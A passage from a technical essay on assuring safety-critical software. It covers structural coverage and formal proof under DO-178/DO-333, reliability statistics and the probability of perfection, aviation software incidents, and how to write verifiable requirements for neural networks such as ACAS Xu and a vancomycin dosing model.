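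Tests that achieve full MC/DC can also miss faults. If the programmer writes "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the program still gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The program fails only in the case TTT, when the furnace is hot and somebody presses the emergency button, and the fuel then keeps flowing. The program with its reset line in the wrong place can also reach full coverage without failing a test, as long as no test involves pressing reset during a demand. Proving that the program meets its contract rules out both faults.

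According to Rushby, MC/DC serves three purposes. The obvious one is thorough testing of the executable. It also forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because the tests come from the requirements while the coverage is measured on the code. A requirement that said only "protect the furnace from overheating" would never lead a tester to TFF, so the requirements need roughly the same branches as the code. Finally, MC/DC exposes unreachable code, which no test based on the requirements can run. Such code is a danger because experience has shown that it sometimes turns out to be reachable after all. (The code of a neural network has very few branches, so networks need other coverage measures.)

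### What replaces coverage when proof replaces tests

A proof involves no test runs, so there is no structural coverage to measure. If engineers dropped the measurement, they would no longer achieve the second and third of Rushby's purposes. DO-333 therefore prescribes four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot call "cover", "complete", "dataflow" and "extraneous".

"Cover" means showing that every requirement has a proof and that every assumption behind the proof is justified. For the furnace, all three clauses of the contract need a proof. The range of the readings follows from the converter's 12 bits, and aiT's bound justifies the timing assumption. Somebody also has to make sure that an operator can't set L to 4,095.

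Requirements are "complete" if they specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. Whether the furnace's trip output should be on depends on three yes-or-no values: demand, reset and the latch's old position. Of the eight possible combinations, the demand clause covers four, the latch clause one and the "otherwise" clause the remaining three, with no overlap. The contract therefore passes the first half of the check.

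It fails the second half, because the latch is also an output. The program stores it for the next run, but the contract doesn't specify its final value. A program could set the trip output correctly and then clear the latch in its last line. Each run would meet the contract, yet the fuel would come back as soon as the furnace cooled, without anybody pressing reset. The repaired program doesn't do this, but the contract needs another clause requiring the latch to be on at the end of each run exactly when the trip output is on.

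Even a complete contract can omit a requirement. If two sensor wires break and both readings drop to 0, the furnace can overheat without "hot" ever becoming true. The contract specifies the wrong output for this case. Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods can't find all missing requirements, and both Airbus and Dassault include a manual review when looking for them.

"Dataflow" means showing that the code has no unintended links between its inputs and outputs. Suppose a programmer, while debugging, adds a line that copies the trip output into a variable belonging to the burner control program, and forgets to remove it. Every clause of the furnace contract still holds, because none of them mentions that variable. A dataflow tool would reveal the extra variable, because it lists everything the function reads and writes. The same list can justify testing each sensor separately, since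 it shows that the program keeps no stale readings.

"Extraneous" means looking for code that no requirement explains. Suppose an old version of the trip program left this line at the end:

```
if L > 4094 then trip := false
```

The precondition limits L to 4,094, so the line never runs under the conditions of the proof, and the proof succeeds. If a memory fault changed L to 4,095, the line would disable even the emergency button. Structural coverage would have revealed the line because no test runs it. DO-333 requires engineers to find such code by review or non-formal analysis, because any practical formal tool would miss some of it. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code to find it. This is quick for thirty lines but takes much longer for a large program.

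### Dividing the work

*Integrating Formal Program Verification with Testing* (Comar, Kanig and Moy, 2012) describes three ways to divide verification between proof and test. A team can prove some functions and test the others, split a single function's requirements between the two methods, or use proof only to replace robustness tests.

In the first and simplest case, the furnace team could prove the voting and latch logic and test the driver, the code that fetches readings from the converter. Drivers often use pointers, which the proof tool of Comar and colleagues doesn't accept in the functions it proves. The proof of the trip logic assumes that the driver returns a number from 0 to 4,095. The team can write this assumption as the driver's postcondition and have the program check it during every test. If the driver returns 5,000, the test stops with an error. When a tested function calls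 a proved one, the program also checks the proved function's precondition.

Comar and colleagues conclude that this combination is at least as strong as testing alone, provided that the whole program avoids certain language features. They don't claim that it equals a complete proof, because the driver could still return a bad value in an untested situation. Dividing one function's requirements between proof and testing is harder to justify, because structural coverage can't show that the verification is complete if tests check only some of the requirements.

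A partly successful proof can still reduce the amount of testing needed. Dierkes's *Combining Test and Proof in MBAT* describes a Rockwell Collins program that combines readings from three sensors by taking the middle value. The program keeps a running correction for each sensor, which it uses to detect faulty sensors. A proof about a mathematical model shows that no correction can exceed 1.0 if every sensor is accurate to within 0.5 units. But the model uses exact arithmetic, while the real program rounds its numbers, and Astrée couldn't prove the limit for the code.

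Astrée did prove a slightly looser limit of 1.0001, provided the middle of the three corrections stays within 0.25 of zero. Tests can therefore add information about this limit only when the middle correction goes outside that range. Astrée also proved that if all the corrections are at most 0.96, they can't exceed 1.0001 in the next step, so a test can exceed the limit only after pushing a correction past 0.96. Random inputs may rarely get that far. In Dierkes's method, an engineer designs a sequence that comes close, and a model checker then tries every possible continuation for a few steps.

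The division also depends on what happens after the first release. Airbus and Dassault found that proofs made maintenance cheaper, because a tool can repeat them. Ochem (2026), chief product officer at the toolmaker AdaCore, had the opposite experience. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, he reports that the latest version of the prover could no longer prove code he had proved seven years earlier, although the code was unchanged and still correct. He estimated that repairing the proof would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. A team can avoid this by keeping the old prover, but then it doesn't get the improvements in the new one.

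### Signs that the combination has failed

An assumption is a warning sign if no test, analysis or design feature supports it, even when every proof has succeeded. The worst case is a precondition that contradicts itself. If someone mistyped the furnace's precondition so that L had to be both below 4,095 and above 4,095, a prover would accept any program, because no input could satisfy the precondition. Comar and colleagues propose automatic checks for such contradictions. Running the program with contract checking enabled also reveals the mistake, because the first call violates the precondition.

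A system can also satisfy a theorem without being useful. The main xv6 theorem specifies which outputs are allowed but doesn't require any, so a computer that never responded would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that a single test, typing a command and getting an answer, rules this out.

If a test fails in a way that a proof had ruled out, then an assumption is false, the model is wrong or the tool is unsound. Until the team knows which, it can't rely on the tool's other results. The developers of seL4 consider an error in their prover very unlikely, since only a small part of it has to be correct and a separate program can check its proofs. They advise sceptics to worry about the assumptions instead. The bug in the eBPF verifier shows that not every checking tool deserves the same confidence.

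Code that no requirement covers can also do harm. When kirancodes had an AI agent fuzz the verified zlib library, almost 106 million runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find a crash in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification or a proof. If a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

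## From evidence of correctness to a failure rate

Aviation's safety targets are failure rates, but DO-178 calls for evidence that software is correct, and for more evidence when a failure would be more serious. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Engineers could measure the failure rate directly instead, but this would take far too long for the rarest failures.

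### How long a test would have to run

A program can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and always gives the same output for the same inputs and stored values, because nobody can predict which inputs it will get. The trip program with its lines in the wrong order fails when somebody presses reset during a demand. If operators do this in one demand out of 200, that is the program's failure rate.

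If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Engineers who want 99% confidence that the rate is below λ need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have had at most a 1% chance of completing it:

e^(−λt) ≤ 0.01, so t ≥ 4.6 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test time t is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. In Rushby's derivation of the 10⁻⁹ target, a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 10⁷ hours over its lifetime, so the test would need 460 times as many hours.

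Some components, like the furnace trip, act only on demand, and their targets are often much easier to test. If p is the probability of failure per demand and n is the number of demands, 95% confidence requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For p = 10⁻³, n is about 3,000. A test rig that simulates one overheating furnace per minute would finish in about 50 hours. The result is valid only if the simulated demands are independent and resemble the real ones. The 3,000 tests can't reveal the reset fault if nobody presses reset during them.

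In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, which is over a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. With one input per day and a tenth of a second per test, the wait drops to 1.3 years for one unit. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so faster testing would save little time.

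Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian inference, which starts from a stated belief (the prior) and updates it with evidence. Suppose an engineer treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T / (T + t). A thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of surviving another thousand. To reduce the chance of failure in the next hour to 10⁻⁹, the engineer would need about a billion hours without a failure.

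### Repairs and redundant versions

Programmers usually find and fix bugs during testing, so the program improves as testing continues. Reliability growth models estimate the failure rate from this trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a ten-hour flight. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

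Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams could each write a program from the same specification, with a voter that takes the majority answer, much as the furnace trip votes on its three sensors. Suppose each program runs once per second and fails once in a million runs. Engineers could test one program to that failure rate in about two months. If the three fail independently, the probability that two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

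The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, which is reasonable for hardware that breaks at random but not for programming mistakes. Different programmers can make the same mistake, and any error in the shared specification affects all three programs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program were run on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

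Engineers can't establish independence by testing either. For the whole system to stay below 10⁻⁹, the rate at which any two versions fail together must also be below 10⁻⁹, and measuring that takes as long as measuring the system. A shorter test can be misleading. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independent versions would fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failures.

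### Possible perfection

The solution to the conundrum is to ask how likely it is that the program can never fail. Rushby credits this idea to Littlewood and to Strigini and a colleague. A program is perfect if it will never cause a safety failure. Perfection is stricter than correctness because it depends on what the requirements should have been. The program that shuts down a furnace at 900 °C is correct but not perfect, because the tubes fail at 850 °C.

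Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor may be able to put a probability on it. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand then has two parts (the vertical bar means "given that the program is"):

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. With cautious upper estimates for the remaining two factors, the result is an upper limit:

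P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Proofs, reviews and requirements-based tests provide evidence about P(imperfect), while long runs of realistic demands provide evidence about P(failure | imperfect). If an assessor believes that the furnace trip has at most a 1% chance of being imperfect, and tests support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand if it is, the assessor can multiply the two and claim 10⁻⁵ per demand. Testing alone would need about 300,000 demands to support that claim at 95% confidence.

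Confidence that a program is perfect is especially valuable over long periods, because the probability of perfection doesn't fall with use. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights in its career. If a critical program fails on average once in ten million flights, the type has only a 70% chance of completing its career without that failure. If the program has a 90% chance of being perfect, the type has at least a 90% chance of doing so, regardless of the number of flights. For a car model that makes three billion trips, even a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per trip leaves only a 5% chance of never failing. By contrast, a nuclear protection system may face only 60 demands in its lifetime, so a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand gives it a 94% chance of handling them all.

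### Nuclear protection and aircraft software

Rushby uses the formula to compare two industries. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) to 1 and typically require enough random testing to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. If they accepted that modest assurance reduces P(imperfect) to 10⁻¹, the tests would only have to support 10⁻² for the same overall result. At 95% confidence, that would cut the failure-free demands required from about 3,000 to about 300.

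Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so P(failure | imperfect) is 1 and the estimated probability of failure depends entirely on the evidence of correctness. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target this way would require the probability that Level A software is imperfect to be at most one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieved this. By 2011 software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries, and the programs involved had run for far less than 10⁹ hours. He estimates that the real failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems extensively, although they don't claim credit for this under DO-178B, and Rushby finds it plausible that these tests support an estimate of 10⁻³ for P(failure | imperfect). That leaves about 10⁻⁴ for P(imperfect), since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. These figures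 are rough, and Rushby acknowledges simplifying the argument. A full treatment has to distinguish rates per hour from probabilities per demand and justify estimating the two factors separately.

### Where the probability of perfection comes from

The formula is only as good as the judgement behind P(imperfect). Bertolino and Strigini would base that judgement on statistics about how many similar programs the company has produced with the same methods, and how many of them turned out to have no faults. The arithmetic is the same as for test demands, with programs in place of demands. Supporting a P(imperfect) of 10⁻¹ at 95% confidence takes about 30 comparable programs, all without faults. Supporting 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000, far more than any maker of flight software is likely to have. Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting such statistics, even where they would be useful.

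They consider a claim of more than 90% plausible in a few cases. One is a claim about a short, extensively checked program with very few branches that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and gives a yes-or-no output. The furnace trip nearly fits this description. Another is a claim limited to particular kinds of failure that a formal proof rules out. For most other programs, they think even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify.

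Realistic testing is useful even when there is strong evidence that a program has no faults, because if it does have one, it may fail often. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that occurred in more than one in a hundred start-ups, and a few hundred realistic tests would probably have exposed it.

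### What later incidents add

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He considers bad requirements the main problem, largely on the basis of incident reports, none of which attributed the failure to a programming error. The evidence is limited, since manufacturers don't publish their internal data and outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident. But it suggests that the development process removes coding errors well and requirements errors much less well.

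Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Both crashes involved MCAS, a software function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. A wrong reading from a single sensor could activate it. In a mailing-list post, Daniels (2020, *Correctness by Construction*) writes that there is no evidence that the software failed to meet its requirements. The engineers appear to have considered only a single activation, but in service MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabiliser reached its limit.

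If Daniels is right, a proof that MCAS met its software requirements would have succeeded, and the aircraft would still have crashed. Three versions written independently from those requirements would have had the same flaw. A section of the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements" seems to contradict him. Both can be true if the code met the software requirements but those requirements did not capture what was intended for the whole system. Rushby located the weakness at this step, between system requirements and software requirements.

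A more recent case is harder to classify. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down without a command, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and links it to a probable switchover between flight control computers. Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data, and Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the affected jets would return to an earlier software version. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records, Airbus identified the software design as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation is continuing.

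The return to an earlier version suggests that an update had made the software more vulnerable. If so, confidence in the perfection of one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. It is still unclear whether the requirements or the code failed to allow for corrupted data. In September 2026 the FAA was also investigating a software fault that could switch off flight guidance on some 737 MAX jets during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Neither case is yet evidence for or against Rushby's finding about requirements.

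For the furnace trip, a proof therefore removes the kind of error that already seems rarer in certified software. Most of the remaining doubt about perfection concerns questions such as whether 2,800 is the right limit and what should happen when two sensor wires break.

### Combining belief with experience

Every demand that a program handles correctly in service adds to the evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but it requires the assessor to state in advance how likely every possible failure rate is, and few assessors can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that they can defend, such as "there is a 90% chance that this program is perfect". It then assigns the remaining probabilities in the way that makes the final claim as weak as possible.

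The table shows the resulting chance that a program that has handled 3,000 demands without a failure also handles all of the next demands.

| Next demands | Prior: every failure probability equally likely | Prior: 90% chance of perfection, worst case otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 91% | at least 99.6% |
| 3,000 | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 30,000 | 9% | at least 92.7% |
| No limit | 0% | at least 90% |

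For the next 3,000 demands, the worst case is an imperfect program that fails about once in 4,200 demands. A program that failed more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed less often would probably survive the next 3,000 demands too. Over an unlimited future, experience does not raise the guaranteed figure above the original degree of belief that the program is perfect, because an imperfect program might have a failure rate so low that 3,000 demands provide no evidence about it.

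The right-hand column uses a result by Strigini and Povyakalo from 2013 for programs that have never failed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to programs that have failed. A single failure rules out perfection, so if the assessor's only stated belief was about perfection, the guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow. This is because the worst case is now a program that nearly always fails and whose successes were due to chance. To get any guarantee after a failure, the assessor must also have had good grounds for other beliefs, for example that the failure probability is very likely below some small limit.

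Salako and Muhammad also measured how much of an ordinary Bayesian result can come from unsupported detail in the prior. If every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept only three probabilities from that prior and assumed the worst about the rest of it. The same claim required between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they divided the range of failure probabilities.

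Operating evidence can also count for less when a system moves to a new environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle in this situation. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment count as about 120 from the new one, under an assumption that links safety in the two. Years of good service from a furnace trip in one plant would likewise count only partially as evidence for its safety in another.

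*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the assumption that demands are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about this assumption, confidence first rises as the failure-free run gets longer and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures can also come from easy conditions that happen to persist. Failure-free experience is therefore weaker evidence than the simple formula implies, unless somebody has checked that the conditions varied.

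### When perfection is out of the question

All the help that the formula gives beyond plain testing comes from P(imperfect) being less than 1. For a neural network that is known to make errors that matter for safety, P(imperfect) is exactly 1, and the formula becomes

P(failure) ≤ 1 × P(failure | imperfect)

Nuclear regulators use the same equation, but they assume the 1 out of caution and could lower it with better evidence. For the network, the 1 is a fact, and proving that the code multiplies and adds the weights correctly doesn't lower it, because the errors come from the weights.

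Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that the error probability of a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, can't fall below some small positive value. As part of their evidence for this limit, they cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which all the detectors made persistent errors.

The formula implies that only the measured failure rate can support a safety claim for such a network. A claim of 10⁻³ failures per demand is feasible, since 95% confidence requires about 3,000 independent demands without a failure. A claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour would again take billions of hours of testing. The measured rate holds only for conditions like those in the test, and the network's known errors make a long failure-free run less likely.

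The records also have to distinguish between kinds of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an autonomous vehicle makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence in the original claim. If the records don't show whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger, a calculation that ignores the difference gives a figure about a thousand times too low.

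To make a stronger claim, engineers must get P(imperfect) below 1 for something other than the whole network. They can limit the claim to a particular kind of failure and prove that the network never produces it, or they can add a guard simple enough to be possibly perfect.

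## Writing requirements for a neural network

To prove that a network never fails in a particular way, engineers need a precise description of that failure. They can write one in a single line for some networks, but nobody knows how to write one for others. The code that runs the network causes little of this difficulty.

### The code is still ordinary software

A program that runs a neural network multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order, so engineers can specify and verify it like any other program. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes an example network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so the network estimates it during takeoff from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken 25 times at half-second intervals.

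The team generated C code from a graphical model and ran it on two processors with several compilers and number formats. On the test data, eight of the nine configurations matched the original network's outputs bit for bit. In the ninth, the processor combined a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, which changed the rounding. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference. The team also used interval analysis, the method that found the overflow in the furnace filter, to show that no sum inside the network can overflow.

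The network on the aircraft doesn't always have to match the trained one exactly. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate how much deviation is tolerable. If a requirement allows an error of 5 units and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 4, the outputs of the version on the aircraft may differ from the trained network's by up to 1 unit.

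The helicopter network always gives the same output for the same input, because the program clears the network's memory before each estimate. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats neural networks as non-deterministic, which isn't true of this one, but it also quotes a more accurate description from an aviation report: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes it likely that a network will do what its developers want, but doesn't guarantee it.

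Ordinary bugs still matter in neural network software. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, ran a standard bug-finding tool on the code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition network. The tool reported memory leaks, security weaknesses and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. Such errors are harder to assess in a neural network than in the furnace trip, where an engineer can see what each variable is for. One wrong number in a large array may or may not change how the network classifies images.

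The weights of the helicopter's neural network are in a separate file, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code or its verification records. The checks on the code hold for any weights within a specified range, even random ones, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the network's estimates are accurate.

### What happens to review and traceability

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny networks that show why weights are hard to review. Each has two inputs, x and y, and three ReLU neurons. One has tidy weights:

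- h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y), h₃ = ReLU(−y)
- output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

A reviewer can work out that this network outputs the larger of its two inputs. The difference h₂ − h₃ always equals y, and h₁ adds x − y when x is greater than y, and 0 otherwise.

The other network has the same structure but untidy weights:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y)
- output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

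For inputs 3 and 2, the network gives 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it gives 9.026, so it also seems to return the larger number, with a small error. But for −5 and −3 it gives 0.07 instead of −3. Few reviewers would notice this failure by reading the weights, even though there are only nine of them, and the ACAS Xu network has 13,000.

Neural networks also make traceability harder. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In the furnace trip, the line that sets the latch exists because of the demand clause. In the untidy network, no weight is there specifically to handle negative numbers or any other case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) adds that it is also difficult to trace particular weights back to the network's design and training data,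 partly because training involves chance. Two training runs with different starting weights normally end with different final weights, and engineers can't trace the difference to any requirement.

Reviewers of ordinary software also look for code that no requirement explains, but a network can behave in ways that no requirement explains without containing any such code. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. No line in the program mentioned snow, so reviewers could not have found the problem by reading the code. Engineers have to look for such shortcuts by experiment, for example by changing the backgrounds of test images, and the report finds that they need better tools for this.

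A proof about a neural network is also harder to divide into parts, because individual neurons have no contracts. Retraining may change every weight, and engineers then have to rerun every proof about the network's behaviour. But in the furnace program, a change to the filter leaves the proof of the latch intact.

### "There is a pedestrian in this image"

For a pedestrian detector, an obvious requirement is "if there is a pedestrian in the image, report one". To prove that the detector meets it, an engineer would have to express "there is a pedestrian" as a formula over the pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and no single number shows whether a pedestrian is present. A rule about upright shapes with two legs would miss somebody in a wheelchair or a child half hidden by a parked car, and it would accept a statue. Bollig similarly argues that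 anyone who could write down a rule for recognising dogs and cats would probably not need a neural network.

A safety requirement written as a formula can miss a network's errors if it relies on the network's own classifications. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives a rule for any object "classified as a pedestrian" in a cone reaching 30 metres ahead of the car. While the object remains in the cone, the network must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. A computer can check this rule, which helps catch detections that flicker. But if the network never classifies a person as a pedestrian, the rule doesn't apply to that person.

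Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and train the network to reproduce the marks. According to the National Academies, these data are in effect the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For example, if developers had trained the untidy network only on pairs of positive numbers, the data would not cover the pair −5 and −3, and an output of 0.07 for that pair would not violate the specification.

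For inputs not among the examples, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between several examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies report warns that some learning algorithms don't reliably behave this way. The examples can also be wrong. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the specified answer for that image is a clear road. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) also points out that a trained network may not even reproduce all its examples.

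Engineers can at least write requirements for the data. The National Academies report finds that they should specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary. Data on pedestrians, for example, might need to vary in height, clothing, lighting, weather and how much of the body is visible. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible because, as Rueß and Burton note, n yes-or-no features divide the possible situations into 2ⁿ cells. Thirty features would give more than a billion.

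The report instead proposes dividing the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, into scenarios such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Each scenario gets its own accuracy target. Developers train the network on increasing amounts of data, plot how its accuracy improves, and estimate from the curve how much data they need to reach the target.

The report also suggests having several teams write the data requirements independently, and treats good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement may be a weaker sign than it seems, because independent teams can overlook the same thing, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The report concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in every respect that matters.

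Even the precondition can be hard to write. For the helicopter network, it is a set of ranges for 14 measurements, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. But a car that may drive itself only in daylight and good weather has to recognise fog. If it uses another neural network for that, this check will sometimes be wrong too.

Networks that replace a table are an exception, because the table gives the right output for every point on a grid of inputs and so is a complete specification for those points. No such table exists for recognizing pedestrians. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate the advisory tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point, and the best designs matched the table on at least 97% of the points.

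### Requirements that engineers can write

When a network's inputs and outputs are physical quantities, engineers can write rules about them. Katz and colleagues wrote ten for ACAS Xu. Four apply to most or all of the 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, directly ahead and approaching. In that case the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols:

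1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the own aircraft, both in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. The network chooses the option with the lowest score, so the rule requires it to choose a turn but doesn't specify which one. The rule also covers only about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space, although head-on encounters are far more important than that small fraction would imply.

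Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applies. But the property concerns a single advisory, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* examined complete encounters under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight and an own aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Some encounters still ended with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart. In one, the own aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network's advisory turned it back.

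The requirements can be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, but this was false for 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8, by contrast, exposed a real fault in the network. The fault could be identified because the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the ten properties don't cover every scenario, and considers specification harder than verification.

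**Local robustness** avoids the need to describe the right answer. A network is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every input x′ whose individual values each differ from those of x by at most δ:

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i ⇒ answer(x′) = answer(x)

This definition of robustness works for images as well as for distances and speeds, because it doesn't mention pedestrians or aircraft. But it doesn't require the answer to be right, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian is robust at every image. A useful network also can't be robust everywhere, because its answer has to change somewhere, and inputs close to that boundary will fail the test. In one ACAS Xu network, the advisory at one test point was stable for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05, while at another it was stable for 0.1. Katz and colleagues conclude that engineers must set the acceptable δ separately for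 each point. Khlaaf and Ryan object that the choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the inputs a network will receive, so it is unclear which safety claim such results support.

**Monotonicity** means that raising a given input never lowers the output. If a network estimated a furnace's temperature from three sensors, engineers would want the estimate never to fall when a reading rises. The larger of two numbers can't shrink when one of them grows, but the untidy network's output falls from 9.026 for 4 and 9 to 9.021 for 5 and 9. Monotonicity rules out some errors, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an estimator that always reported 20 °C would satisfy it.

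**Output limits** keep the output within a stated range. The final step of the helicopter network restricts the weight estimate to between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum takeoff weight. Code this simple is easy to prove correct. But an estimate within the limits can still be badly wrong, and the upper limit prevents the network from reporting that a helicopter is overloaded.

None of these requirements makes the helicopter's estimate accurate. Valot and colleagues could not specify the right output for each input, so they required the average error on test data to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. The measured average was 1.9%, which could still include an error of 30% on one takeoff in a hundred. Statistical requirements like this one are common for learned components. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025)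 found that most of the requirements in an industrial case study of aircraft perception were probabilistic. Engineers can check such requirements only by testing, and the result depends on how well the test data represent real use.

### From a dosing limit to a network property

A rule about a network is most useful when engineers derive it from a safety requirement for the whole system. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The system requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts. The network's inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it outputs a dose every 12 hours.

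The derivation uses a standard model of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug:

1. After a dose, the concentration from that dose rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is k times the dose, where k depends on the patient.
2. If the doses are far enough apart, every earlier dose has passed its peak when the next one is due, so the concentration it contributes can only fall.
3. If the concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), the total therefore can't exceed c + k·f(c) before the next decision.
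4. If that sum is within the limit, the patient is still within the limit at the next decision, and the argument repeats for every later dose.

The network therefore needs only one property:

c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe

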